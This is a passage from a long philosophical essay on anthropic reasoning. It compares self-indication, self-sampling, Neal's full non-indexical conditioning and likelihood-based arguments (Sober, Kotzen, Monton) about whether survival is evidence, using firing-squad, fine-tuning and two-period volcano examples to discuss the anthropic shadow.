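Under *full non-indexical conditioning*, your evidence is that someone exists with exactly your memories, including the trivial ones. You ignore the further fact that this person is you. Neal advises including everything you remember because it is hard to tell which facts are relevant in puzzles about one's own existence, and an irrelevant fact leaves the answer unchanged. For example, someone forecasting tomorrow's weather doesn't need the name of their kindergarten teacher, but including it wouldn't change the forecast.

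In one example, a researcher recruits you for an experiment with anywhere from 1 to 20 subjects, each number equally likely. You sit alone, toss a coin three times and get heads, tails, tails. If you condition only on the fact that some subject got this sequence, 20 subjects become about 7 times as probable as one. That can't be right, because more tosses would change the figure, even though the tosses have nothing to do with the number of subjects.

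Neal instead treats everything about you as evidence. Suppose each subject has a tiny chance ε of sharing all your characteristics. The chance that one of *n* subjects shares them and also gets your sequence is then very nearly *n*ε/8, so 20 subjects are 20 times as probable as one, whichever sequence you got. You would get the same answer by reasoning that a larger experiment was more likely to recruit you.

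This rule gives the same results as self-indication, including 5/14 in the two-period example, unless the universe is so large that it probably contains exact duplicates of you. People who may live later have different memories from yours, so they do not affect the probabilities, and the doomsday argument does not arise.

Neal checks such answers by asking what a companion with the same information would conclude. In his example, a sailor who visits a woman in each of two ports tosses a coin to decide whether to have one child or two. If it lands heads, he will have one child, in the port listed first in a guidebook he has not yet read. If it lands tails, he will have a child in each port. You are his child and know all this, but not whether you have a half-sibling. Your mother is the companion. She had a 1/2 chance of having his child if the coin landed heads and was certain to have one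 if it landed tails, so she gives heads a probability of 1/3.

Neal thinks you should agree with your mother, and it is hard to see what you know that she doesn't. Like Thomas's Martian, she would have been there either way. Yet someone who applied self-sampling with a reference class of only the sailor's children would answer 1/2.

The main difficulty with Neal's rule is that it leads people to favour a crowded universe. Brewer and colleagues imagine a woman called Alice who has spent her whole life in a cell and knows nothing about astronomy. She starts out thinking that the chance of life arising on a suitable planet is equally likely to fall in any of many tenfold ranges. Under Neal's rule, her own existence makes her 99.9% sure that the chance is above 1 in 1,000.

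Neal accepts that people should prefer the theory with denser observers when two theories describe universes of the same size and differ only in how densely observers occur. If the theories differ in the size of the universe, he thinks we can't draw a clear lesson from the presumptuous philosopher, because thought experiments that extreme have produced spurious paradoxes before. That worry is reasonable, but cosmologists do have to compare universes of different sizes.

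### Adding a chance of being selected

Neal briefly considered an alternative that he called "Full Indexical Conditioning". It supposes that everyone has a unique "essence", and that people should condition on having their own. He saw no reason to bring in anything so mystical. Brewer and colleagues later revived the name for a rule that doesn't need essences. It multiplies two probabilities:

$$P(\text{Alice exists and is selected}) = P(\text{Alice exists}) \times P(\text{Alice is selected} \mid \text{Alice exists})$$

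The first factor is Neal's. The second is 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of observers in the reference class, as in self-sampling. The authors picture a professor who is writing a program to analyse its user's memories and can't predict which of the *N* observers the user will be. They don't believe that anything literally selected Alice.

Suppose that Alice knows she was born in Wales, and has read that the United States exists, but has no idea how many people live in either country. Each Welsh person has a tiny chance ε of matching her in every detail. If she counts herself as selected from the people of the two countries, the likelihood is

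$$(N_{\text{Wales}}\,\varepsilon)\times\frac{1}{N_{\text{Wales}}+N_{\text{USA}}}\;\propto\;\frac{N_{\text{Wales}}}{N_{\text{Wales}}+N_{\text{USA}}}$$

This is the Welsh share of the combined population. Alice's birth is therefore evidence that the share is large, though it isn't direct evidence about the total. If she thought every share from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand, her probability that Wales is the larger country rises from 1/2 to 3/4. She is badly wrong, but this reasoning would lead nearly everyone born in the two countries to the right answer, because nearly all of them are American. Neal's rule omits the second factor, so under it her evidence would favour a large Welsh population and have no bearing on the American one.

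The second factor brings back the problem of the reference class. If Alice counts herself as selected from everyone in the United Kingdom and North America, the denominator is different, and so, apparently, is the conclusion. Brewer and colleagues reply that the new likelihood is still a share, and that it splits into two others:

$$\text{Welsh share of everyone} = \text{UK share of everyone} \times \text{Welsh share of the UK}$$

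Alice belongs to each of these groups, and her evidence favours a higher share for each. The paper concludes that the choice of class only seems to matter because people ask about headcounts when they should ask about shares. It adds that the class must be large enough for the question. To learn about the Welsh share of the UK, Alice needs a class that includes everyone in the UK. If the class contains only Alice, the second factor is always 1 and the rule reduces to Neal's.

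Brewer and colleagues treat the doomsday argument the same way. Alice's birth rank is one of her details, so she can exist only if the total number of humans is at least that large. Beyond that, the total affects only the second factor, 1/*N*. They therefore accept the doomsday argument, which they describe as mildly favouring smaller totals. Alice can also apply it to the whole genus *Homo*, where it again favours a smaller total. They regard these as overlapping arguments about two populations and consider both sound.

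But the choice of reference class can make a big difference even when the class is large enough. Suppose that humanity will total either 200 billion or 200 trillion people, and that the universe contains another 200 trillion observers whatever happens to humans. Alice's birth rank favours the smaller total by 1,000 to 1 if she counts herself as selected from humans, but by only about 2 to 1 if she counts herself as selected from all observers. Switching to shares doesn't help, because a smaller human total also means a smaller human share, and her evidence counts against a smaller share. Brewer and colleagues say that such links between quantities are normal. They offer only intuitive arguments for their claim about reference classes, and leave a formal theory for later.

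They also accept the stranger result that someone who discovers she is the last human alive should take this as evidence that few people ever lived, since she would be an unlikely pick from a long history. They point out that she could hardly be sure there were no other survivors, and that she would know a good deal about past populations anyway.

For the two kinds of planet, the rule matches self-sampling and Neal's rule matches self-indication. The two rules therefore disagree only where a later observer may or may not exist. Under both rules, survivors in period two count their survival as evidence of safety.

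### Matching the known chances

Another approach begins with what the philosopher David Lewis named the Principal Principle. Under it, someone who knows that a coin has a 1/2 chance of landing heads should normally be 50% confident that it will. Thomas relied on this principle in his cases of the Martian and the dog, and had defended it at length in an earlier paper, *Doomsday and Objective Chance* (Thomas 2021).

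The difficulty is deciding when to apply it. Suppose a volcano has a known 1/2 chance of ending life after period one. There is one person in period one and, if life survives, one more in period two. Someone who doesn't yet know which period it is could match the chance straight away, or could make sure of matching it after learning that it is period one:

| | Matching the chance before | Matching the chance after |
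|---|---|---|
| Life ends, and this is period one | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Life survives, and this is period one | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Life survives, and this is period two | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Probability that life ends, before learning the period | **1/2** | 1/3 |
| Probability that life ends, after learning it is period one | 2/3 | **1/2** |

The probability of extinction can't be 1/2 in both of the last two rows. Learning that it is period one rules out one of the two possibilities in which life survives, but not the single possibility in which it ends, so the probability of extinction must rise. Philosophers call this the Sleeping Beauty problem. In the usual version, a coin toss decides whether Beauty wakes once or twice, and a drug makes her forget the first awakening.

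Thomas sets his credences equal to the chances after learning who he is and when he lives. People who use chances in ordinary life already know this about themselves, at least roughly. In his version of the doomsday argument, there is a 1/2 chance that 100 billion people will ever live and a 1/2 chance that 100 quadrillion will. Someone who learns that they are the 70-billionth person should give each total a credence of 1/2. This implies that, before learning their position, they should have favoured the larger total by a million to one. Thomas isn't troubled by that because nobody is ever in such a bizarre state of ignorance, and he would "let the chips fall where they may" there.

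Someone who matches the chance at the earlier moment is in effect a self-sampler. In period one, they will be 2/3 confident that the volcano is going to end life, although it hasn't erupted yet and they know the chance is 1/2. They will be less pessimistic about past eruptions. If there may be a third period, a survivor in period two who makes this choice puts the probability of a dangerous planet at 0.40 instead of 0.36. That is still below the 1/2 they started with, so even this choice doesn't produce an anthropic shadow. Thomas objects that this choice would complicate all reasoning about chance, because people could not even estimate the bias of a coin without first working out how each toss might affect the number of people who ever live.

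*Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability* (Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to match the chance twice, by adding the possibility that you never exist. In the volcano example, each of the three possible observers gets a probability of 1/4, and the last 1/4 goes to a world where life ends and you were never born. Extinction then has a probability of 1/2 before you know anything, even that you exist. It falls to 1/3 when you learn only that you exist, and returns to 1/2 when you learn that it is period one. This is self-indication, and it works only if you can learn that you exist.

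They also prove a result that counts against Neal. If "I am having this experience" supports exactly the same conclusions about the world as "someone is having this experience", then no way of assigning probabilities can match the chance at both points, provided that every possibility gets some probability. In their example, a person sees a green room on Monday. If a fair coin lands heads that night, someone will see another green room on Tuesday. Someone sees a green room however the coin lands, so a person who sees one keeps the probability of heads at 1/2. But if they then learn that it is Monday, heads must become less probable than tails, even though no one has tossed the coin yet.

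Neal has an answer to this, since he doesn't think two people's experiences are ever exactly alike. For example, a fly may crawl up the wall on Monday and down it on Tuesday. With enough detail of this kind, his rule matches the later chance. The objection therefore applies only to perfect duplicates, a case he deliberately set aside.

Duplicates are a problem for Thomas too. If the 100 quadrillion people were a million exact copies of the first 100 billion, scattered across a vast universe, you couldn't tell from any observation which copy you were. His principle would then make you extremely confident of the larger total, and he accepts this. The principle also applies only when the chances are known, and two theories of physics usually don't come with a chance of being true, so he has to extend it by analogy to apply it to the presumptuous philosopher.

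Thomas notes that the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has defended a similar view. *Chance Deference De Se* starts instead from two situations in which the usual principle fails. In one, people lose track of the time. In the other, they can know a fact without evidence even though it was a matter of chance. Thomas illustrates the second with Suzy, who decides to call whichever side of a fair coin comes up "Topper". She can be certain that Topper will come up, although that side has only a 1/2 chance. Gallow's generalized principle covers both situations and has what he calls surprising consequences for Sleeping Beauty.

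### Deciding without a probability

*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2011) argues that probability is the wrong tool for these problems. If Beauty's experiment ran many times, the coin would land heads in half of the runs but at only a third of her awakenings, and frequencies don't determine whether she should count runs or awakenings. Bets don't settle it either, because the best bet depends on how much she cares about her other awakenings. Armstrong proposes working out what people should do from things everyone agrees on, such as the coin's chances, what the people want, and the fact that identical people will choose alike.

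Bostrom's machine, which makes two men if its coin lands heads and one if it lands tails, shows how this works. Suppose each man in the dark can buy a ticket that pays one dollar if the coin landed heads. If the price is *x*, two men gain 1 − *x* each after heads, and one man loses *x* after tails. Men who care about everyone's total winnings should buy if

$$\tfrac12\times 2(1-x) - \tfrac12 x > 0$$

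which means paying up to 67 cents. Men who care about the average should pay only up to 50 cents, because the second winner doesn't raise the average. The first group bets like followers of self-indication and the second like followers of self-sampling, yet they agree on every fact.

Neal had complained that choosing a reference class reflects an ethical judgement, if it reflects anything, and so shouldn't affect beliefs about the world. Armstrong builds this into his theory by identifying the reference class with the people someone cares about. He also concludes that the doomsday argument gives no reason to fear extinction more than the objective probabilities warrant. Adlam (2024) similarly argues in *Against Self-Location* that purely self-locating probabilities simply encode our practical goals and that no way of setting them is rationally compelling.

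This won't satisfy someone who wants to know how dangerous the planet is, since people with different values may act on different numbers. But they don't in the two-period example. Suppose people in period two can pay *x* for insurance that returns 1 if the planet is dangerous. Someone planning for them in advance knows that there is a 1/4 chance of a dangerous planet whose life survives and a 9/20 chance of a safe one. The insurance is worth buying if

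$$\tfrac14(1-x) > \tfrac{9}{20}x, \qquad\text{that is, if } x < \tfrac{5}{14}$$

The planner arrives at the same price whether it cares about the total or the average, because both kinds of surviving planet have had two people. That price matches the plain Bayesian answer, and finding it doesn't require deciding whether survival is evidence.

Christopher King uses the same kind of planning to argue that people who believe in the anthropic shadow would reject it on reflection. He imagines a coin that can land on zero or one and is equally likely to be fair or to always land on zero. Before each toss, you state the probability that it will land on one, and a friend gets up to 1,000 cookies depending on how accurate you were. If the coin lands on one, you die, but your friend keeps the cookies.

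After seven zeros, someone who refused to learn from survival would still say 25%, while the ordinary calculation gives 1 in 258. If you had to choose a policy before the game, you would want your future self to use the ordinary calculation and treat survival as evidence, because refusing to would lose your friend about 30 cookies on average on that one forecast.

King also gives a more general argument. Suppose that instead of dying, you became a ghost who could only do nothing, and every outcome stayed as good or bad as before. Your best policy would be the same, because the ghost couldn't affect anything. But you would never stop existing, so you would have no reason to correct for an anthropic shadow. Since the best policy is the same when you can die, you have no reason to correct for one then either.

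King's argument requires someone to choose the policy before the danger arrives, a limitation he admits when discussing the doomsday argument. He could not have made plans before the universe began, and he sees no guarantee that he would have started from the same priors if he had. The same problem applies to the Earth's distant past, when no one was alive to plan for a sterilizing eruption. His argument is much stronger for dangers that people face knowingly and more than once.

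### Wolves and marbles

Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, argues that these puzzles are about how to assign probabilities when nobody has said how something was selected, not about observers in particular. He thinks they would all work just as well with balls, as Leslie's emerald example does. Statisticians have studied many cases of this problem under the name *length-biased sampling*. For example, if the gaps between buses are equally often 8 and 16 minutes, a passenger who turns up at random is twice as likely to arrive in a long gap. The average wait is therefore 6 minutes and 40 seconds instead of 6 minutes.

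Burock thinks self-indication applies this correction where it doesn't belong. If a forest contains one pack of five wolves and another of ten, a wolf you spot at random probably comes from the larger pack. But suppose there is only one pack, equally likely to have five wolves or ten, and someone is certain to show you a wolf from it. You then learn nothing about the size of the pack from seeing the wolf. Burock says the presumptuous philosopher is in the second situation, because there is only one universe and she was bound to find herself in it.

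The objection does little to weaken the rule that Brewer and colleagues propose. They say the rule would work for a rock, which could serve as evidence about rocks in general. The objection also doesn't show that survival is uninformative. Suppose the pack had a 1/2 chance of surviving the winter if it was small and a 9/10 chance if it was large. If you see a wolf in spring, the probability that the pack was small falls to 5/14, as in the two-period example. No one would reject this inference on the grounds that you could not have seen a wolf if the pack had died.

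Burock would not extend this to people. He calls "I observe" a precondition of inquiry, so any universe we consider must already be compatible with our existence. This fits poorly with his main claim, because it gives a person's own existence a status that the wolf's doesn't have.

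## Whether one's own existence can be evidence at all

Others before Burock have given a person's own existence a special status, and philosophers have argued about this for decades, mostly in a debate about God. Life seems to require that certain constants of physics, such as the strength of gravity, have values within narrow ranges. Supporters of the *fine-tuning argument* say such values are more probable if a designer chose them than if they arose by chance. Critics reply that nobody could have observed values outside those ranges, just as nobody could find a sterilizing eruption in their own planet's past.

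John Leslie answered the critics with a story about a firing squad. Expert marksmen shoot at a prisoner, and all of them miss. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he would be right to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose.

Suppose twelve marksmen each independently miss one shot in ten when trying to hit. The chance that all twelve would miss was one in a trillion if they were all trying to hit, and close to one if they meant to miss. So even if the prisoner had thought beforehand that the chance of a plot to miss was only one in a million, he should now favour it by about a million to one.

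The philosopher Richard Swinburne told a similar story about a kidnapper whose machine draws one card from each of ten packs. The machine explodes and kills the victim before he can see the cards unless all ten are the ace of hearts, which has a chance of about 1 in 145 quadrillion. The victim sees ten aces of hearts and concludes that someone rigged the machine. The kidnapper tells him not to be surprised, since he could not have seen any other cards.

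The kidnapper is right that the victim could not have seen other cards, but that doesn't explain why the machine drew aces. Azhar and Linnemann (2024), in *Rethinking the Anthropic Principle*, put a similar limit on Carter's principle. They think it can explain away our surprise at a measured value but doesn't explain the value as a physical theory would. In 1973, the physicists Barry Collins and Stephen Hawking wrote that the universe looks the same in every direction "because we are here". Roush (2003), in *Copernicus, Kant, and the anthropic cosmological principles*, argues that their reasoning is acceptable only if it isn't really an explanation.

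### Sober's likelihoods

The philosopher Elliott Sober defended the critics' reply by asking which likelihoods to compare. Let E be the prisoner's observation that he is alive, and let I be the fact that he is there to observe anything. M is the hypothesis that the marksmen meant to miss, and K is the hypothesis that they meant to kill. If the prisoner takes I for granted, then

$$P(E \mid M, I) = P(E \mid K, I) = 1$$

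He was certain to observe that he was alive, given that he was there to observe it, so his observation favours neither hypothesis. Sober used the same comparison against the fine-tuning argument, with a designer and chance in place of M and K.

The comparison comes from Eddington's fishing net, where a catch of large fish means little if the net could not have caught small ones. It draws on the sound principle that people should use all their evidence. Kotzen (2012), in *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments*, gives the example of a snake slithering towards someone, which is a reason to fear death unless the person also knows that it is a corn snake, which is harmless to people. Sober thought it would be the same kind of mistake to leave out the fact that we are there to observe.

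In 2003, however, Sober agreed that the prisoner should become more confident that the marksmen meant to miss, as Monton (2006) reports in *God, Fine-Tuning, and the Problem of Old Evidence*. His reason was that we have data about how people behave but none about how often universes permit life. He later revised his account of the prisoner but not his conclusion about the universe. According to a forum discussion, *Does probability refute evolution?*, he still holds in his 2018 book *The Design Argument* that a selection effect defeats the fine-tuning argument.

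If Sober's comparison applied to the prisoner, the prisoner's survival would be strong evidence for a chaplain who watched the execution but no evidence for the prisoner. This is because the chaplain could have seen the prisoner die. The two would know the same facts and still disagree, as would Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars if only Jill may count the Earth's survival as evidence. Kotzen considers this a disadvantage of the view.

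The result is also strange for a rule meant to correct for an observer's standpoint. Roush compares Carter's weaker principle to the work of Copernicus, and argues that science sometimes has to mention human beings to be objective. Copernicus allowed for the Earth's motion and got a picture of the planets that didn't depend on standing on the Earth. One would expect a correction for being the prisoner to bring his opinion closer to the chaplain's, but this rule moves it further away.

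### Which facts to take for granted

Sober's comparison requires a way to decide which facts belong in I. The size of the holes in the net clearly does. But it is also a fact about the angler's method that it caught a large fish. If I includes that fact, a large catch has probability 1 whatever is in the pond, even if the net would have caught the smallest fish. If I always included the outcome in this way, nothing would ever be evidence for anything. Kotzen calls the question of which facts to include the line-drawing problem.

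Weisberg (2005), in *Firing squads and fine-tuning*, argues that Sober included too much in the background information. Kotzen reads Weisberg as allowing only conditional facts about what a person could not have observed. The angler may assume "If a fish is small, I won't catch it", and the prisoner may assume "If I am dead, I won't observe it", but the prisoner may not assume that he is alive.

This gives sensible answers in both cases. An angler who was certain to catch something was certain to catch a large fish, so the catch is no evidence about the pond. The prisoner's assumption leaves open whether he would survive, so his chance of observing that he is alive is still one in a trillion if the marksmen meant to kill him. On this approach, someone in period two of the two-planet example could assume that nobody observes their own extinction, but not that life survived period one. The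 probability of danger would then be 5/14.

A related difficulty is how specific the assumed observer should be. Azhar and Linnemann imagine applying Carter's principle to "Joe, a 24-year old Cantabrigian". Joe could not exist if his parents or grandparents had never met, but those meetings should not affect what a cosmologist expects to observe. Azhar and Linnemann propose replacing the observer in the principle with physical conditions that a theory can describe, such as small density variations in the early universe.

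That suits cosmology, but suppose Joe's grandmother caught a fever before she had any children, and he wonders how deadly it was. If he had to take for granted everything that his existence required, he could learn nothing from her recovery, even though a neighbour who knew the same family history could.

### Putting the observer back into the evidence

Kotzen thinks the search for the right background facts is a mistake. He treats facts about how people got their evidence as more evidence, so the likelihood for any hypothesis H is the probability of E and I together:

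$$P(E, I \mid H) = P(E \mid H, I) \times P(I \mid H)$$

Sober's comparison uses only the first factor on the right. The second factor is the probability that the observation would take place in that way. Leaving it out makes no difference if it is the same under both hypotheses, as with an ordinary net. But Kotzen also describes a case much like Thomas's purpose-built net, in which an assistant who knows what is in the pond hands over a net with large holes only if most of the fish are large. The second factor then differs between the hypotheses, so receiving the net is itself evidence.

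In each of these cases, E has probability 1 once I is given, so everything depends on the second factor:

| Case | What I says | Probability of I under each hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary net | The net has large holes | Equal for ponds of large and small fish | No evidence |
| Assistant's net | The net has large holes | Near 1 if most fish are large, near 0 if most are small | Strong evidence of large fish |
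| Firing squad | The prisoner is there to observe | Near 1 if they meant to miss, one in a trillion if they meant to kill | Strong evidence that they meant to miss |
| Two planets | Someone is alive in period two | 9/10 if the planet is safe, 1/2 if it is dangerous | Evidence of safety, by 9 to 5 |

The line-drawing problem also disappears. Adding E to I does no harm, because the formula then counts the same fact only once. It no longer matters whether we treat the prisoner's observation or his being there to make it as the evidence.

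Even if Sober's likelihoods are correct, the prisoner could still be a million to one confident that the marksmen meant to miss. Someone who assumes I when working out likelihoods must also assume it when setting priors, and the prisoner's opinion before the execution didn't assume it. Given that he is there, the odds are already about a million to one in favor of a plot, and his observation doesn't change them.

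The same point applies to anyone who keeps the probability of a dangerous planet at 1/2. Besides setting both likelihoods to 1, they must hold that the two planets are equally probable given that life reached period two. If the chance of survival is 1/2 on the dangerous planet and 9/10 on the safe one, this requires the dangerous planet to have had a probability of 9/14 before anyone assumed that life survived. Someone who keeps to 1/2 after ten such risks would have needed to start at 99.7%. No single starting probability gives 1/2 in both periods, so the longer life has lasted, the more probable they must think it was at the start that the planet was dangerous.

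A follower of Carter could insist that priors begin with our existence and that there is no earlier opinion to recover. This position is consistent, but it gives up the connection between these priors and the chances in the example.

### Learning from what one already knows

Another objection is that our survival can't be evidence because everyone who considers the question already knows that they exist, and conditioning on a certainty doesn't change any probabilities. Monton replies that this reasoning would rule out far too much evidence. For example, astronomers had measured the shift in the point of Mercury's orbit closest to the Sun before Einstein proposed general relativity, yet physicists took the shift as support for his theory. Philosophers call the difficulty of accounting for such cases the *problem of old evidence*.

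One common solution is to imagine being unsure of the old fact, work out the probabilities one would then have, and condition on the fact as if one had just learned it. Monton calls these imagined probabilities ur-probabilities. An ideal reasoner who had considered every theory from the start wouldn't need them, but real people often think of a hypothesis after they have the evidence for it.

Monton also has an example in which our existence plainly matters. God tells you that a closed box holds a black or a white ball, and that a random number from 1 to 20 determined both its colour and whether the universe would permit life:

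| Number | Does the universe permit life? | Ball |
|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | No | Black |
| 10 | No | White |
| 11–19 | Yes | White |
| 20 | Yes | Black |

Ten of the twenty numbers give a white ball, so the probability of white starts at 50%. But you know that the universe permits life, so the number was at least 11, and nine of the ten remaining numbers give a white ball. You should therefore be 90% confident that the ball is white. You could never have observed a universe without life, and you already knew that this one permits it, but neither fact is a good reason to stay at 50%.

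The hard part is imagining that you don't know you exist. Monton points out that there are many ways to do this. You could imagine knowing the laws of physics but not the constants, or knowing what particles there are but not the laws. He sees no rule for choosing between these ways, and the fine-tuning of the constants strengthens the case for God under only some of them.

This is less of a problem for natural disasters. We can imagine an Earth that already has life, and volcanoes with unknown chances of erupting, and ask how likely life was to last. We know something from geology and biology about what eruptions do to living things, much as Sober thought our knowledge of people helps the prisoner. We have no similar knowledge of how often universes get constants like ours.

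Monton warns against double counting, however. Most people's belief in God already rests partly on facts that require a universe with life, such as the existence of eyes or of Jesus, so they shouldn't add the existence of life as if it were new evidence. A geologist would make the same mistake if she chose a prior of 1/2 for a dangerous planet because she knew how long life had lasted, and then lowered it to 5/14 because life had survived.

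### Before the shots

The prisoner was alive before the marksmen fired and could already have had an opinion about their intentions. He could even have planned to conclude, if he survived, that they had meant to miss. We lack that advantage because no one was around to form an opinion about the early Earth. The same problem limited King's argument about choosing a policy in advance.

Kotzen doesn't think it matters whether a person existed earlier. Suppose you learn that you began as a fertilized egg in a laboratory dish. The doctors either stored the egg carefully or threw it around the room, which would very probably have damaged it. It seems clear that your existence is evidence that they were careful, even though you had no opinions at the time. A critic could say that the egg was already you, so you did go through the danger in some sense.

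A change to Leslie's story avoids that reply. Suppose the prisoner later has a daughter, who would never have been born if the marksmen had killed him. No part of her existed when they fired. Her father tells her everything he knows. If he can learn from his survival only because he was alive beforehand, she must agree that he is right to be almost certain of a plot but remain undecided herself. That is hard to believe, because if she knows how accurate the marksmen were, she doesn't need to have held an opinion before the execution to infer a plot.

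We are in much the same position as the daughter. Life existed on Earth before each large eruption, and we would not exist if one of those eruptions had wiped it out. The daughter doesn't need her father's views, so it doesn't matter that our ancestors had no views on volcanoes to pass down to us.

The origin of life is different because there was no earlier life to go through that danger. Carter's original argument was about how often life begins. Anyone who thinks prior existence matters could reasonably compromise by accepting his conclusion about the origin of life and still counting life's later survival as evidence, but they would have to give up the anthropic shadow for eruptions and impacts.

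As Thomas argued, Jack can't tell by thought alone that he is an Earthling, so he has no special knowledge of his planet's survival. He learns from geology and biology that humans needed a long past without a fatal eruption. Even if humans couldn't exist without such a past, it doesn't follow that they can know about it before looking at any evidence.

This is a good reply to anyone who says that survival is too obvious to count as evidence. But it doesn't fully answer Sober, because his background facts can include things learned by observation. An angler has to look at the net to learn the size of its holes. Jack might likewise learn how his existence depended on the eruptions and then treat his existence as a background fact. Thomas's reply is much stronger when combined with Kotzen's, because a fact that people have to discover can be more probable under one hypothesis than another.

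### What each answer costs

People who won't count their own existence as evidence must accept that the prisoner and the chaplain can know the same facts and rightly disagree. If they make an exception for the prisoner because he was alive beforehand, they must accept the same disagreement between him and his daughter. They must also stay at 50% in Monton's example of the ball, or explain why existence counts as evidence there but not on a dangerous planet.

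People who count their own existence as evidence lose a quick answer to the fine-tuning argument. Kotzen accepts this, and adds that he has defended the argument against only one objection. Monton mentions two others, neither of which depends on a selection effect. The physicist Steven Weinberg was unimpressed by the supposed examples of fine-tuning, and the philosopher Jan Narveson suggested that God's ways would be too mysterious for us to predict what kind of universe God would make.

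They also have to decide which fact about their existence to count. If they count "I exist", they may end up favouring large populations, as the presumptuous philosopher does. Kotzen sets aside cases with several possible observers. If they count only "someone is alive in period two", they get 5/14 without favouring large populations, as long as there is just one planet. With enough planets, someone would almost certainly be alive somewhere even if most were dangerous.

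## Whether the number of other inhabited planets matters

The two-period example has a single planet, and the chance that anyone is alive in period two is 1/2 if the planet is dangerous and 9/10 if it is safe. Suppose instead that there are a million planets, either all dangerous or all safe, with equal probability. Each has one observer in period one and, if life survives, one more in period two. Somebody is practically certain to be alive in period two either way, so that fact is no longer evidence about whether the planets are dangerous. But a person who finds themselves in period two may still have learned something about this, depending on the rule they follow.

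About 500,000 people live in period two if the planets are dangerous, and about 900,000 if they are safe. Under self-indication, we weight the two universes by these numbers, so the probability of danger is 5/14, the same as with one planet.

Self-sampling uses shares instead. The dangerous universe has 1.5 million observers in all, a third of them in period two. The safe universe has 1.9 million, and 9/19 of them are in period two. The probability of danger is therefore

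$$\frac{\frac13}{\frac13+\frac{9}{19}} = \frac{19}{46} \approx 0.41$$

The answer changes again if the reference class contains only people alive in period two. Every member of that class is in period two in both universes, so both likelihoods are 1 and the probability of danger stays at 1/2. Survival is therefore no longer evidence, and the anthropic shadow returns.

A large population elsewhere has the opposite effect. Suppose the class also includes ten million observers who are safe from volcanoes and know they don't live on one of these planets. The dangerous universe then has 11.5 million observers and the safe one 11.9 million. Because these totals are so close, self-sampling gives almost the same answer as self-indication.

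| Rule, with very many planets | Likelihood if dangerous | Likelihood if safe | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-indication | In proportion to 5 | In proportion to 9 | 5/14 ≈ 0.357 |
| Self-sampling, all observers | 1/3 | 9/19 | 19/46 ≈ 0.413 |
| Self-sampling, period two only | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Self-sampling, all observers and ten million elsewhere | 1/23 | 9/119 | 119/326 ≈ 0.365 |

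Lukas Finnveden pointed out these effects in the forum discussion of Thomas's paper, where he worked through the case of two planets. It doesn't take many planets to get close to the limit:

| Number of planets | Self-indication | Self-sampling, all observers | Self-sampling, period two only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.357 | 0.357 | 0.357 |
| 2 | 0.357 | 0.385 | 0.431 |
| 10 | 0.357 | 0.408 | 0.4998 |
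| Very many | 0.357 | 0.413 | 0.5 |

For full non-indexical conditioning, let ε be the chance that a given observer in period two has exactly your memories, and let N be the number of planets. The probability that at least one person has them is

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon\right)^N \text{ if dangerous,}\qquad 1-\left(1-\tfrac{9}{10}\varepsilon\right)^N \text{ if safe}$$

Brewer and colleagues use an expression of the same form for the chance that Alice exists somewhere. When Nε is tiny, the two probabilities are in the ratio 5 to 9 and the answer is about 5/14, or 0.36. As Nε grows, both probabilities approach 1 and the answer approaches 1/2. The answer is 0.40 when Nε is 1, 0.48 when it is 5 and 0.498 when it is 10.

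That requires an extremely large universe. If your memories amounted to a billion independent yes-or-no facts, N would need about 300 million digits. But in an infinite universe with a copy of everyone somewhere, the anthropic shadow would return under Neal's rule.

Trammell argues that the 19/46 isn't a partial shadow, though it might look like one too. Someone who follows self-sampling in period one, before any volcano could erupt, already puts the odds of danger at 19 to 15, because a larger share of observers live in period one if the planets are dangerous. In period two the odds are 19 to 27, so survival has multiplied them by 5/9, the same factor as in the plain Bayesian calculation.

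The extra pessimism is therefore the doomsday effect, which was present from the start. With one planet, the effect disappears in period two because the observer then knows there are two observers in total, but with a million planets it persists because the total is still uncertain.

### A class of contemporaries

In the first table, only the narrow class produces a real shadow. Crisford had already tried this way of rescuing the shadow in *Against Anthropic Shadow*. He borrowed it from the usual explanation of why the Earth suits life so well, which is that there are a great many planets and observers can only live on the suitable ones. If some planet was bound to have observers whatever the rate of catastrophes, perhaps people can ignore how improbable their own planet's survival was. The bias in their record would then remain, because that improbability was what cancelled it.

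Crisford found that this works only if the class is limited to observers who live at the same point in their planet's history as we do. He couldn't say what "the same point" means for aliens. It might be 4.5 billion years after a planet forms, 3.7 billion years after life begins, or 100,000 years after someone first uses language.

Crisford also applied Bostrom's test that a scientifically respectable conclusion shouldn't depend much on the choice of reference class. Bostrom uses this test against the doomsday argument, which depends on a very inclusive class. Crisford thinks the anthropic shadow argument fails it too, because it depends on a very exclusive one.

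The blogger Scott Alexander was less worried by strange reference classes, which he thought might be unavoidable in any reasoning about one's own existence. Trammell replied that he expected any principle that preserved the anthropic shadow to have stranger implications than either self-sampling or self-indication. He later said that nobody seemed to have argued for a reference class of this kind.

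Someone had, however, published a rule with the same effect. Lacki (2023), in *The Noonday argument*, keeps a separate set of probabilities for each position that an observer might occupy, such as "second generation". He compares a theory on which each world has an even chance of reaching a second generation with one on which every world does. Someone in the second generation who starts from scratch asks only whether *any* world got that far. With N worlds, the first theory made this probable to degree

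$$1-\frac{1}{2^{N}}$$

The observer favours the safer theory by 2 to 1 if there is one world, but is almost exactly neutral if there are ten. The same reasoning, applied to the dangerous and safe planets, gives the numbers in the last column of the second table.

Lacki illustrates this with a future in which civilization collapses and only a few thousand people survive. A million years later, an intelligent species descended from them discovers what happened. Lacki thinks these descendants should not conclude that humanity had been likely to survive, because a large universe could contain a billion Earths where humanity died out for each one where it survived.

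On this view, someone from the first generation who lives to see the second one born may count that as evidence, and so favours the safer theory by 2 to 1 however many inhabited worlds there are, but their child, who knows just as much about what happened, may not. The prisoner and his daughter had the same problem. Lacki allows the child to adopt the parent's conclusion if the child sees their own work as continuing a scientific programme that the parent began. But it is hard to see why the way the child sees their work should affect how dangerous the planet is.

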